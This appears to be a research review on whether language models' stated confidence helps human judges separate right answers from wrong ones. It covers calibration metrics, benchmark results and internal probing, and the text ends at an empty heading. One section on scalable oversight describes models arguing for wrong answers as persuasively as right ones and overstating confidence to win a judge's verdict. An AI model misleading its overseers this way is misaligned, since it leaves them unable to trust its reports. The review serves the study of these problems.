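# Does a Language Model's Stated Confidence Help Human Judges Tell Right Answers from Wrong Ones?

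## What stated confidence is and how its use to a judge is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People ask these models about medicine, law, programming and other subjects, and often cannot tell whether the answer is right. They may lack the training, time or source documents to check it, so they rely on signs of reliability, such as how fluent the answer is, how long it is, or whether it comes with reasons. Another sign is the model's stated confidence, which is its own statement of how sure it is ("I am 80% sure", "probably", "I'm not certain, but"). Much of the research literature calls this verbalised confidence. The judge is the person who has to accept or reject the answer, and the question is whether stated confidence helps the judge accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

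Asking the model for its reasons does not remove the difficulty, because an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model arrived at its answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) make this point in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* and propose that the judge rely on small checks instead. For example, an organiser who doubts that a conference schedule is free of conflicts can pick one of its J requirements at random and check whether the schedule meets it. A schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies. Where such checks exist, the judge has little need for the model's stated confidence. But a diagnosis or an interpretation of a contract does not divide into items that a lay person can look up, so stated confidence may be one of the few things the judge can use.

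### Stated confidence, token probability and behaviour

A model gives off signals of confidence in at least three forms, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, keep apart. Token probability is the one that exists without anyone asking for it. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

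p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The probability a model assigns to its answer is the probability of that piece of text, not the probability that the text is true. "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer to a question about the first American president, yet they split the probability between them. Researchers avoid this problem by offering lettered options, or by showing the model its own answer and reading the probability it assigns to the word "True". Ordinary readers do not see the probability in either case.

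Stated confidence is part of the text a model writes. The model produces "80%" in the same way as any other words, and nothing in that process forces the number to agree with its token probabilities. A model can also show its confidence through behaviour, by hedging, expressing doubt or refusing to answer. Whether it refuses depends on both its confidence and its threshold for answering, so a model instructed to be careful will refuse more often at the same level of confidence.

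An experiment at Google DeepMind measured token probability, stated confidence and abstention on the same questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices each and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. In a separate pass, they asked the model to place its confidence in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then asked the questions again and allowed the model to abstain. Token probability and stated confidence each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other, so neither is just a copy of the other. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

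### Three links from the model to the verdict

Stated confidence is useful to a judge only if the model has information about its own correctness, its statement reflects that information, and the judge uses the statement well.

There is fair evidence that models have information about whether their answers are right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks, and they improved with model size. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question at all, but this skill carried over only in part to new kinds of task, where the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues decoded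 a model's internal activity just before it answered and found a richer signal there than in either the token probabilities or the stated confidence.

It is more doubtful whether a model's stated confidence carries this information. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in their review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that measures taken from token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence in words does, and they distinguish what a model represents from what it expresses. The form of the question also matters. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in three ways: as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing,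 where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the three measures ran from −0.07 to 0.25, but should have been high if all three measured the same quantity. On the numerical scale the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, and in over a quarter of those cases the same model passed when a wrong answer would lose points.

To use a model's stated confidence, a judge has to notice it, read it on the right scale, and weigh it against any other available evidence, including the judge's own knowledge. The result is the judge's confidence in the answer, which can be far from the model's. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures the judge's confidence by asking people for the probability that a model's answer is correct, then evaluates those probabilities with the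 same measures that researchers apply to the model's confidence. A judge with no knowledge of the subject and no other clue cannot sort right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does, and can easily do worse.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with frequency. Of the answers to which a model gives 80%, 80% should be right, and the same should hold at every other level:

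P(right | confidence = p) = p

Average confidence above average accuracy is overconfidence. The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin the weight of its share of the answers:

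ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The best possible value is zero. The result depends somewhat on where the bins fall. A more serious weakness for this purpose is that a model can reach zero even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Discrimination is the ability to do exactly that. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (the ROC curve), written AUC or AUROC. The curve itself plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, but the area has a plainer meaning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, bet that the right one carries the higher confidence, and the AUC is how often the bet wins.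 With c⁺ for the confidence of the right answer and c⁻ for that of the wrong one, and with ties counted as half a win,

AUC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ · P(c⁺ = c⁻)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect sorting. How ties are counted matters for stated confidence because models repeat the same few round numbers. Some papers, including one by Steyvers and colleagues, print the formula without the half for ties. Taken literally, that formula would give a model that always stated the same confidence a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

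AUC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it stays the same if they are all compressed into the range from 90% to 99% without changing their order.

The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a model that says 50% every time gets 0.25. The score splits into three parts, a result that Ghosh and colleagues take over from weather forecasting:

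Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, averaged over the levels. Lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so it doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

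The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that anyone paid or trained by it does best, on average, by reporting the probability they really hold. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has chance q of being right and states p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. Many natural-looking rules lack the property. Charge the plain distance between p and the outcome, and a forecaster who believes 70% expects to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming 100%. A rule of that sort teaches exaggeration.

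### One hundred answers

An example shows how these measures can give different results, and which of them matters to a judge. Three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right.

Model A gives 70% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% confidence for 60 of its 100 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right. Model C sorts its answers into the same two groups as B but gives 99% confidence for the first group and 90% for the second. The judge knows nothing about the subject and accepts any answer with a stated confidence above 50%. A verdict is correct if the judge accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

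| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% on all 100 | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 |
| Right answers | 70 | 54 and 16 | 54 and 16 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 78 | 70 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. He accepts every answer and is right 70 times, the same as if he had been told only that the model is right 70% of the time.

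Model B is equally well calibrated, but its stated confidence separates the answers into a higher-confidence group of 60 and a lower-confidence group of 40. The judge accepts the 60 (54 correct verdicts) and rejects the 40 (24 correct verdicts), for a total of 78 correct verdicts. The AUC is calculated from the 2,100 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,296 pairs, and the two are tied in 708. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79. In the three-part form of the Brier score, uncertainty is 0.21 for every model in this example. Resolution improves Model B's score by 0.06, and there is no reliability penalty.

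Model C has the same resolution as Model B, but it incurs a penalty of 0.105 for poor reliability, so its score is slightly above that of a model that says 50% to every question. A judge who takes its percentages at face value accepts all 100 answers and gains nothing from them. The percentages are still informative, because a judge who learns that this model's "90%" means the answer is probably wrong, and accepts only the answers marked 99%, gets the same 78 correct verdicts as with Model B.

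Calibration still matters, because an overconfident model can leave the judge worse off than no model when mistakes are heavily penalized. Suppose the judge gains one point for accepting a right answer, loses three for accepting a wrong one, and scores nothing for rejecting an answer. The judge should then accept an answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. With Model A's calibrated 70%, the judge rejects every answer and scores zero. With Model B, the judge gains 36 points. With Model C, a judge who takes the stated confidence literally loses 20.

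Real models show both faults. The numerical replies that Ghosh and colleagues collected were bunched at 90 and above, like Model C's, while the calibrated figures they derived from verbal labels resemble Model A's. On 842 test items, 28% of which the models had answered correctly, confidence from the labels had a lower ECE (0.033) than agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question (0.068). But it achieved this largely by staying close to the average. It had half the resolution of the agreement measure (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may well behave differently, but relying on ECE alone can be misleading for any model.

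### What sorting is worth to a person

The judge in the example could only accept or reject the model's answer. Often a judge can also answer the question himself, and the value of the model's confidence then depends on how good his own answer would be. Li and Steyvers (2025) work this out formally in *Beyond Accuracy*. An ideal judge follows the model when its chance of being right, given its stated confidence, exceeds his own, and otherwise uses his own answer. With Model B, a judge who replaces the 40 doubtful answers with his own, each right with chance h, ends up with 54 + 40h right answers. This is more than the 70 he would get by always following the model only if h is above 0.4. A judge who is right 55% of the time gets 76, while one who guesses among four options gets 64. If a judge's own answers are no better than the model's doubtful ones, good sorting doesn't help him unless he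 can leave the question open or pass it to someone who knows more.

They also tested the idea on 110 people, who watched moving dots for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most frequent. Each person gave an answer, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 66% for four of the five groups and varied only how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC. People's final accuracy was 67% at an AUC of 0.50, 69% at 0.76, 73% at 0.89 and 78% at 0.99. The fifth group's assistant was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99. Those people also reached 78%, ahead of the three groups whose assistant was more accurate but had a lower AUC.

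Researchers differ on whether a model's developers should care more about calibration or discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense favour calibration and call AUC less useful in deployment because it doesn't show whether the numbers themselves mean anything. Li and Steyvers stress discrimination because a simple adjustment afterwards can often repair calibration, while poor sorting usually needs changes to the model. The answer depends largely on whether the judge gets feedback. The people watching the dots learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they had ample opportunity to work out what the assistant's numbers meant. Someone who asks a model one question about a contract must take "90%" at face value, so for that reader a Model C is hardly better than a Model A.

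### Oversight, and models that argue

Feedback is scarcest in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose a game in which two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Their hope for debate depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which they leave to be tested by experiment. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In the standard version, used by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, it chooses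 which answer to argue for. Zhang and colleagues note that an ordinary user weighing one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy.

That position has a known weakness. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models in place of human judges, and in open consultancy the consultant convinced them equally well whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Its arguments didn't help the judges tell right answers from wrong ones, much like the stated confidence of a Model A that reports 99%.

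A model arguing for an answer also has a reason to overstate its confidence. In the debate game, each side maximises its probability of winning, and the rules do not reward it for reporting its doubts accurately. If a judge leans towards the more confident speaker, the best figure to state is 100%, whatever the model's own information suggests. A consultant defending a wrong answer is under the same pressure. Once every speaker says 100%, a sensible judge ignores the number. An opponent may restrain overstatement by exposing it, which is part of the case for debate over consultancy, but this requires a judge who punishes overstatement once it is exposed. The alternative is to change the debaters' reward by applying a proper scoring rule to the probabilities they state.

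## Asking current models how sure they are

A model that answers a question doesn't usually add how sure it is, so researchers have to ask. The simplest request puts the question and the confidence into one prompt:

> In which year did the Suez Canal open? Give your answer, then the probability that it is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100.

A model asked for a year and its confidence in the answer might reply "1869, 97". Researchers can vary the confidence scale, the number of answers they request, whether the model works through the problem first, and whether they ask for its confidence with the question or afterwards. Each choice can change the confidence the model states, so a finding that a model is overconfident by ten points applies to that model with that prompt.

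### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach a percentage or a word to its answers. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's success rate on problems of that type. On new questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, against 0.34 for a fixed guess. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the fixed guess at 0.153. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for percentages without this training. On factual questions, these percentages were usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express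 Their Uncertainty?*, got less encouraging results from five models on eight sets of questions, many of which required reasoning. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and the average AUC ran from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4. The largest change since then is reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found them better calibrated than comparable non-reasoning models, though a few rarely mentioned how confident they were while working until the researchers forced them to.

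### What each format changes

A verbal scale replaces the percentage with a phrase from a fixed list. Tian and colleagues used one that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Researchers must convert such phrases into probabilities to score them, and the choice of conversion greatly affects the score. When Tian and colleagues used the meanings that 123 people gave the phrases in a survey, GPT-4's ECE on science exam questions was 0.148. When they instead assigned each phrase the accuracy of answers given with that phrase on other questions, the ECE for the same phrases fell to 0.028. Readers understand "likely" roughly as the people in the survey did, so the lower ECE applies to a reader who has a conversion table for that model.

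Researchers disagree on how much the wording matters when asking a model for a numerical confidence rating. *I-CALM* (2026) tried several paraphrases of the request on the small model GPT-4o mini and got Brier scores with overlapping confidence intervals. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence is fairly sensitive to changes in the prompt, though less so in larger models.

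Asking for several candidate answers, each with its own probability, is the best-known remedy for overconfidence. The idea comes from psychology research in which people became less overconfident after considering why they might be wrong. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one and kept the most probable, its ECE on the science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.056. Its stated confidence became more modest but no better at sorting right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured sorting by the model's accuracy when it answers only the questions on which it is most confident, averaged over all cut-offs, and this went from 0.843 to 0.815. Xiong and colleagues found some gain in sorting with GPT-3.5, whose average AUC was 0.65 with several guesses and 0.56 with a single answer after step-by-step reasoning.

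The timing of the request determines what the number refers to. *CALIBER* (2026) sets out the difference. Before any reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem:

P(right | question)

After the answer, it can estimate whether this particular answer is right:

P(right | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Calibrated confidence stated before each attempt would be 60% every time. Confidence stated afterwards could in principle be 90% for a sound solution and 20% for a faulty one. A judge assessing a single answer needs the later estimate, because the earlier one is the same for right and wrong answers.

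Reasoning before estimating confidence doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Tian and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning brought no noticeable improvement in calibration on factual questions. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason through school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. That gives an excellent ECE of 0.064, but, as with the invented Model A, the stated confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

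A researcher can also ask for the confidence in a later message, or in a fresh conversation that shows the model the question and a proposed answer. With ChatGPT on trivia questions, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.068 when the model gave its confidence with the answer and 0.131 when they asked for it in a second message. The fresh conversation gave Xiong and colleagues their most consistent gains with GPT-4. A fresh conversation may help because the model no longer treats the answer as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks for the model's confidence in each of the four options in turn, including the wrong ones.

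Repeated sampling does without a statement altogether. The researcher asks the same question M times and takes the share of replies that agree with the original answer:

confidence = (number of replies that match the answer) / M

By measuring agreement among five replies from GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues raised the average AUC from 0.56 to 0.73. It rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on school mathematics, but only from 0.52 to 0.66 on professional law. Measuring agreement can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, and using M replies takes M times as much computation. They also weighted each reply by its stated confidence. With GPT-4, this raised the AUC on five of six question sets but lowered it on mathematics from 0.84 to 0.41, which is worse than chance, and the average stayed at 0.67.

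Of these formats, repeated sampling has the clearest benefit for sorting right answers from wrong ones, but an ordinary user sees only one reply and any confidence stated in it. Developers seldom publish how accurate that stated confidence is in their newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Two tests by outside researchers in 2026 provide some of this missing data.

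### Eleven models and the LifeEval test

For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan before running the study, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. They tested five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1), all from 2024 or 2025.

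The questions came from six sets. Four were ordinary tests: true-or-false trivia, science questions, reading passages from the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and logic puzzles from the LSAT (the law school equivalent). For these, the model reasoned briefly and chose an answer, and on the multiple-choice sets it also gave a probability for every option. The fifth set, HaluEval, supplied finished answers, about half of them deliberately false. The researchers told the model that each answer was its own and asked only how likely it was to be correct. They built the sixth set, LifeEval, themselves.

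On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap depends on the mix of hard and easy questions, because the models were overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on the easy ones. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on average and was right 36% of the time. On the reading passages, it stated 79% and was right 93% of the time. A judge who used stated confidence to choose between GPT-4o's answers from the two sets would have favored the less accurate set.

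Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. Michael and colleagues explain it the same way in models, arguing that stated confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder. But difficulty is hard to measure in ordinary tests, and what is hard for people may be easy for a model. LifeEval avoids this problem by using questions whose true probabilities are known.

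A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and the age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers then calculate the actual probability from American life tables. For a guess k, a margin of r years, a current age a and a sex s, it is

p(k, r | a, s) = Σ Sᵢ(a, s) · qᵢ(s), summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

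where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached that age dies at it. The difficulty of a question is one minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve. A narrower margin makes the question harder and leaves everything else the same.

With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The reasoning models did much better than the chat models, although their guesses were hardly more accurate:

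| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Statements in multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The fifth row gives the hard-easy effect as a slope. If a model states the same confidence for every question, its overconfidence rises by one point for each point of difficulty, so the slope is 1. Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80%, had a slope of 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05.

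Some of the reasoning models may have recalled the life tables, which are public. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to screen the replies, and it found strong signs of recall in 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. The hard-easy effect persisted in the replies without such signs. At least part of the reasoning models' advantage also persisted, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no trace of the tables and still had an ECE of 0.037. Claude Haiku 3, its counterpart among the chat models, had an ECE of 0.270 on its replies without such signs.

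The study reports no AUC. Its closest measure of how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the correlation of 0.94, which probably overstates how much that confidence would help a judge. Each LifeEval question includes the margin of error, so a reader can also see that a guess is less likely to be right within one year than within twenty. Judges have a harder time telling a right answer from a wrong one when the two questions look equally difficult.

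HaluEval comes closer to that problem, and the models differed widely on it. Just over 52% of the supplied answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 96%, while o3's averaged 54%, with an ECE of 0.02. That low ECE doesn't show that o3 was more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, because a model that stated 52% for every answer would also have a low ECE.

Michael and colleagues also removed 54 replies with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", for which they had planned no scoring rule. They then kept only the questions that every model had answered in usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. The results therefore cover confidence given as a number on request and exclude doubts expressed in words without prompting.

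### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private so that developers can't train on them. Their fifteen entries include GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, two smaller versions of GPT-5, six Claude models up to Opus 4.6, and four Gemini models up to 3.1 Pro Preview. All three companies have since released newer models.

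The benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has fifty questions of each of four kinds. Some require the model to imagine a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Others require exact arithmetic or the recall of a single word at a given place in a well-known book. The rest are about practically unknowable details, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers asked each model to choose one of four options and state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means a random guess. They put every question to each model three times. If a model refused to answer, they picked an option at random and recorded its confidence as 25%.

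They scored the replies by the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random among four options and says 25% every time expects

0.25 · (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 · (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

and five of the fifteen models did worse than that. They were right more than half the time, so their trouble lay in the confidence they stated.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a random guesser who admits to guessing gets a low Brier score when his answers are predictably bad. A more demanding and more relevant test compares each model with a version of itself that gives the same answers but always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. That version's Brier score is the uncertainty term of the three-part formula (accuracy times error rate). A model can score lower only if its stated confidence is higher, on average, for its right answers than for its wrong ones. The last column below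 applies this calculation to the published accuracies.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
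| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 improves on the constant statement by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 0.040. Their Brier scores are equal to three decimals because Gemini makes fewer mistakes, but Claude's stated confidence better indicates which of its answers are wrong. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The tied Brier scores are weak support for this, but the ECE figures also support it, and a smoothed version of the ECE shows a clearer difference (0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini).

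Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at the bottom of the table, do no better than always stating the same confidence would. This alone doesn't prove that they fail to sort right answers from wrong ones, since bad calibration can hide good sorting, as with the invented Model C. The evidence is more direct for Flash-Lite, whose stated confidence is either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and whose accuracy hardly changes with it. Claude Opus 4.6 uses the whole range, and its accuracy rises steadily with its stated confidence.

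Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard level, but was slightly worse at the highest level, at 0.121. Flash-Lite did not score well, even though it was one of the most recent models tested.

The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score close to those of the best two models. The volunteer was less accurate than those models but had the lowest ECE and the largest improvement over a constant, 0.103. One person is too few to represent people in general.

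ConfidenceBench doesn't report an AUC either, and its four kinds of question raise the same problem as LifeEval's margins. Nearly all the models were good at arithmetic and cautious about the unknowable questions. A judge can already see that a model is unlikely to know the colour of a kiosk, so part of the improvement over a constant confidence may come from warnings the judge doesn't need. ConfidenceBench doesn't report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within each kind of question, which would show how much of the improvement remains without those warnings.

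### The signal inside the model

Both tests measure only a model's stated confidence, so they can't show whether an overconfident model lacks information about its errors or has it but fails to express it. To find out which, Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

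As such a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some quantity from this list by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The weights define a direction in the space, and the prediction is higher for points further along it.

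Miao and Ungar fitted two such probes. For the accuracy probe, they asked the model to solve a problem, without mentioning confidence, and recorded the internal numbers just before it began its answer. They had it answer each problem 50 times and fitted the probe to the share of answers that were right. For the confidence probe, they asked the model only to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure it was that it could solve the problem, and fitted the probe to that rating.

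Both probes worked. On questions held back for testing, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, positions along the accuracy direction correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual success rate. The average positions for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91 if both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

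They then compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two sets of weights. In Qwen2.5-7B the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The internal estimate of success and the number that the model states run along almost perpendicular directions.

A small cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random directions in so large a space are also nearly perpendicular, and different weights can make almost the same predictions. Miao and Ungar therefore took ten directions for each quantity and compared the two groups, which were about as far apart as random ones. When they removed all ten accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The accuracy directions alone explained less than 6% of the variation in stated confidence.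 These results support their interpretation that the model states its confidence largely without using its own estimate of success.

Miao and Ungar also found the directions another way, by taking the difference between the average internal numbers for high and low values. With this method, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, so the two directions partly opposed each other. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But their combined prompt asks for the confidence first, so any interference can't come from reasoning that the model has already written. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that confidence stated after an answer is worse.

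### Steering the stated number

Probes find correlations. To test whether the confidence direction actually controls the statement, the researchers changed the internal numbers and watched the result, a technique known as steering. They put each question to the model under eleven instructions, most of them urging some degree of caution or boldness. For each question they subtracted the average internal state behind statements below 25% from the average behind statements above 75%. The mean of these differences over all questions gave a steering vector v, which they added to the model's internal state h while it was producing its rating:

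h′ = h + α · v

A positive α should raise the stated confidence and a negative one should lower it. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 65% without steering, 23% with α at −0.75 and 99% with α at +0.75. The other two models' confidence shifted in the same directions, though Qwen2.5-7B's shifted much less on some question sets. A vector from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on trivia and general knowledge questions. Vectors from the base models also worked on the versions trained to follow instructions, moving Llama's average from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%.

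The stated number can therefore move across most of the scale without any change in the question or in what the model has learned. Miao and Ungar used this steering to correct the model's stated confidence. For each mathematics problem, they took the accuracy probe's estimate as the target and chose the α that would produce that number on average. The model rated its confidence in one pass and solved the problem in another, so the steering could not affect the solution. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. Miao and Ungar calculated these figures by comparing average confidence with average success over 50 attempts at each problem, so they are not directly comparable with the ECEs from LifeEval or ConfidenceBench.

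The gain for a judge is smaller than those figures suggest. The probe reads the model's state before it answers, so it estimates the chance of solving the problem, the first of the two probabilities that *CALIBER* distinguishes. That estimate can help a judge spot questions the model often gets wrong, but it is the same for a right and a wrong answer to a given question. Miao and Ungar report no AUC for the corrected statements. Steering can't add information that the probe lacks, and a developer could show users the probe's estimate directly.

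The experiment shows that, in these three models, much of the information that would help a judge is present before the model answers but missing from its stated confidence. This agrees with the richer internal signal that Kumaran and colleagues found. Training might therefore get more of that information into the stated confidence without making the model more knowledgeable.

It is unknown whether the same holds for the leading models. Miao and Ungar tested nothing above 8 billion parameters and say the pattern may differ at larger scales. ConfidenceBench gives some reason to expect a difference, because Claude Opus 4.6 beat a constant by more than it could have if its stated confidence had no connection with its accuracy. Outsiders can't check this because the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini don't give them access to the models' internal numbers. Users can rely only on the stated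 confidence and the rest of the answer.

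## What readers infer from a model's explanation

Chat models tend to explain their answers whether or not they state their confidence, and readers use those explanations to judge whether the answers are right. In experiments published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues measured how accurate these judgments are. They asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right, then compared these estimates with the model's own token probabilities, which the readers never saw.

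### Models, questions and readers

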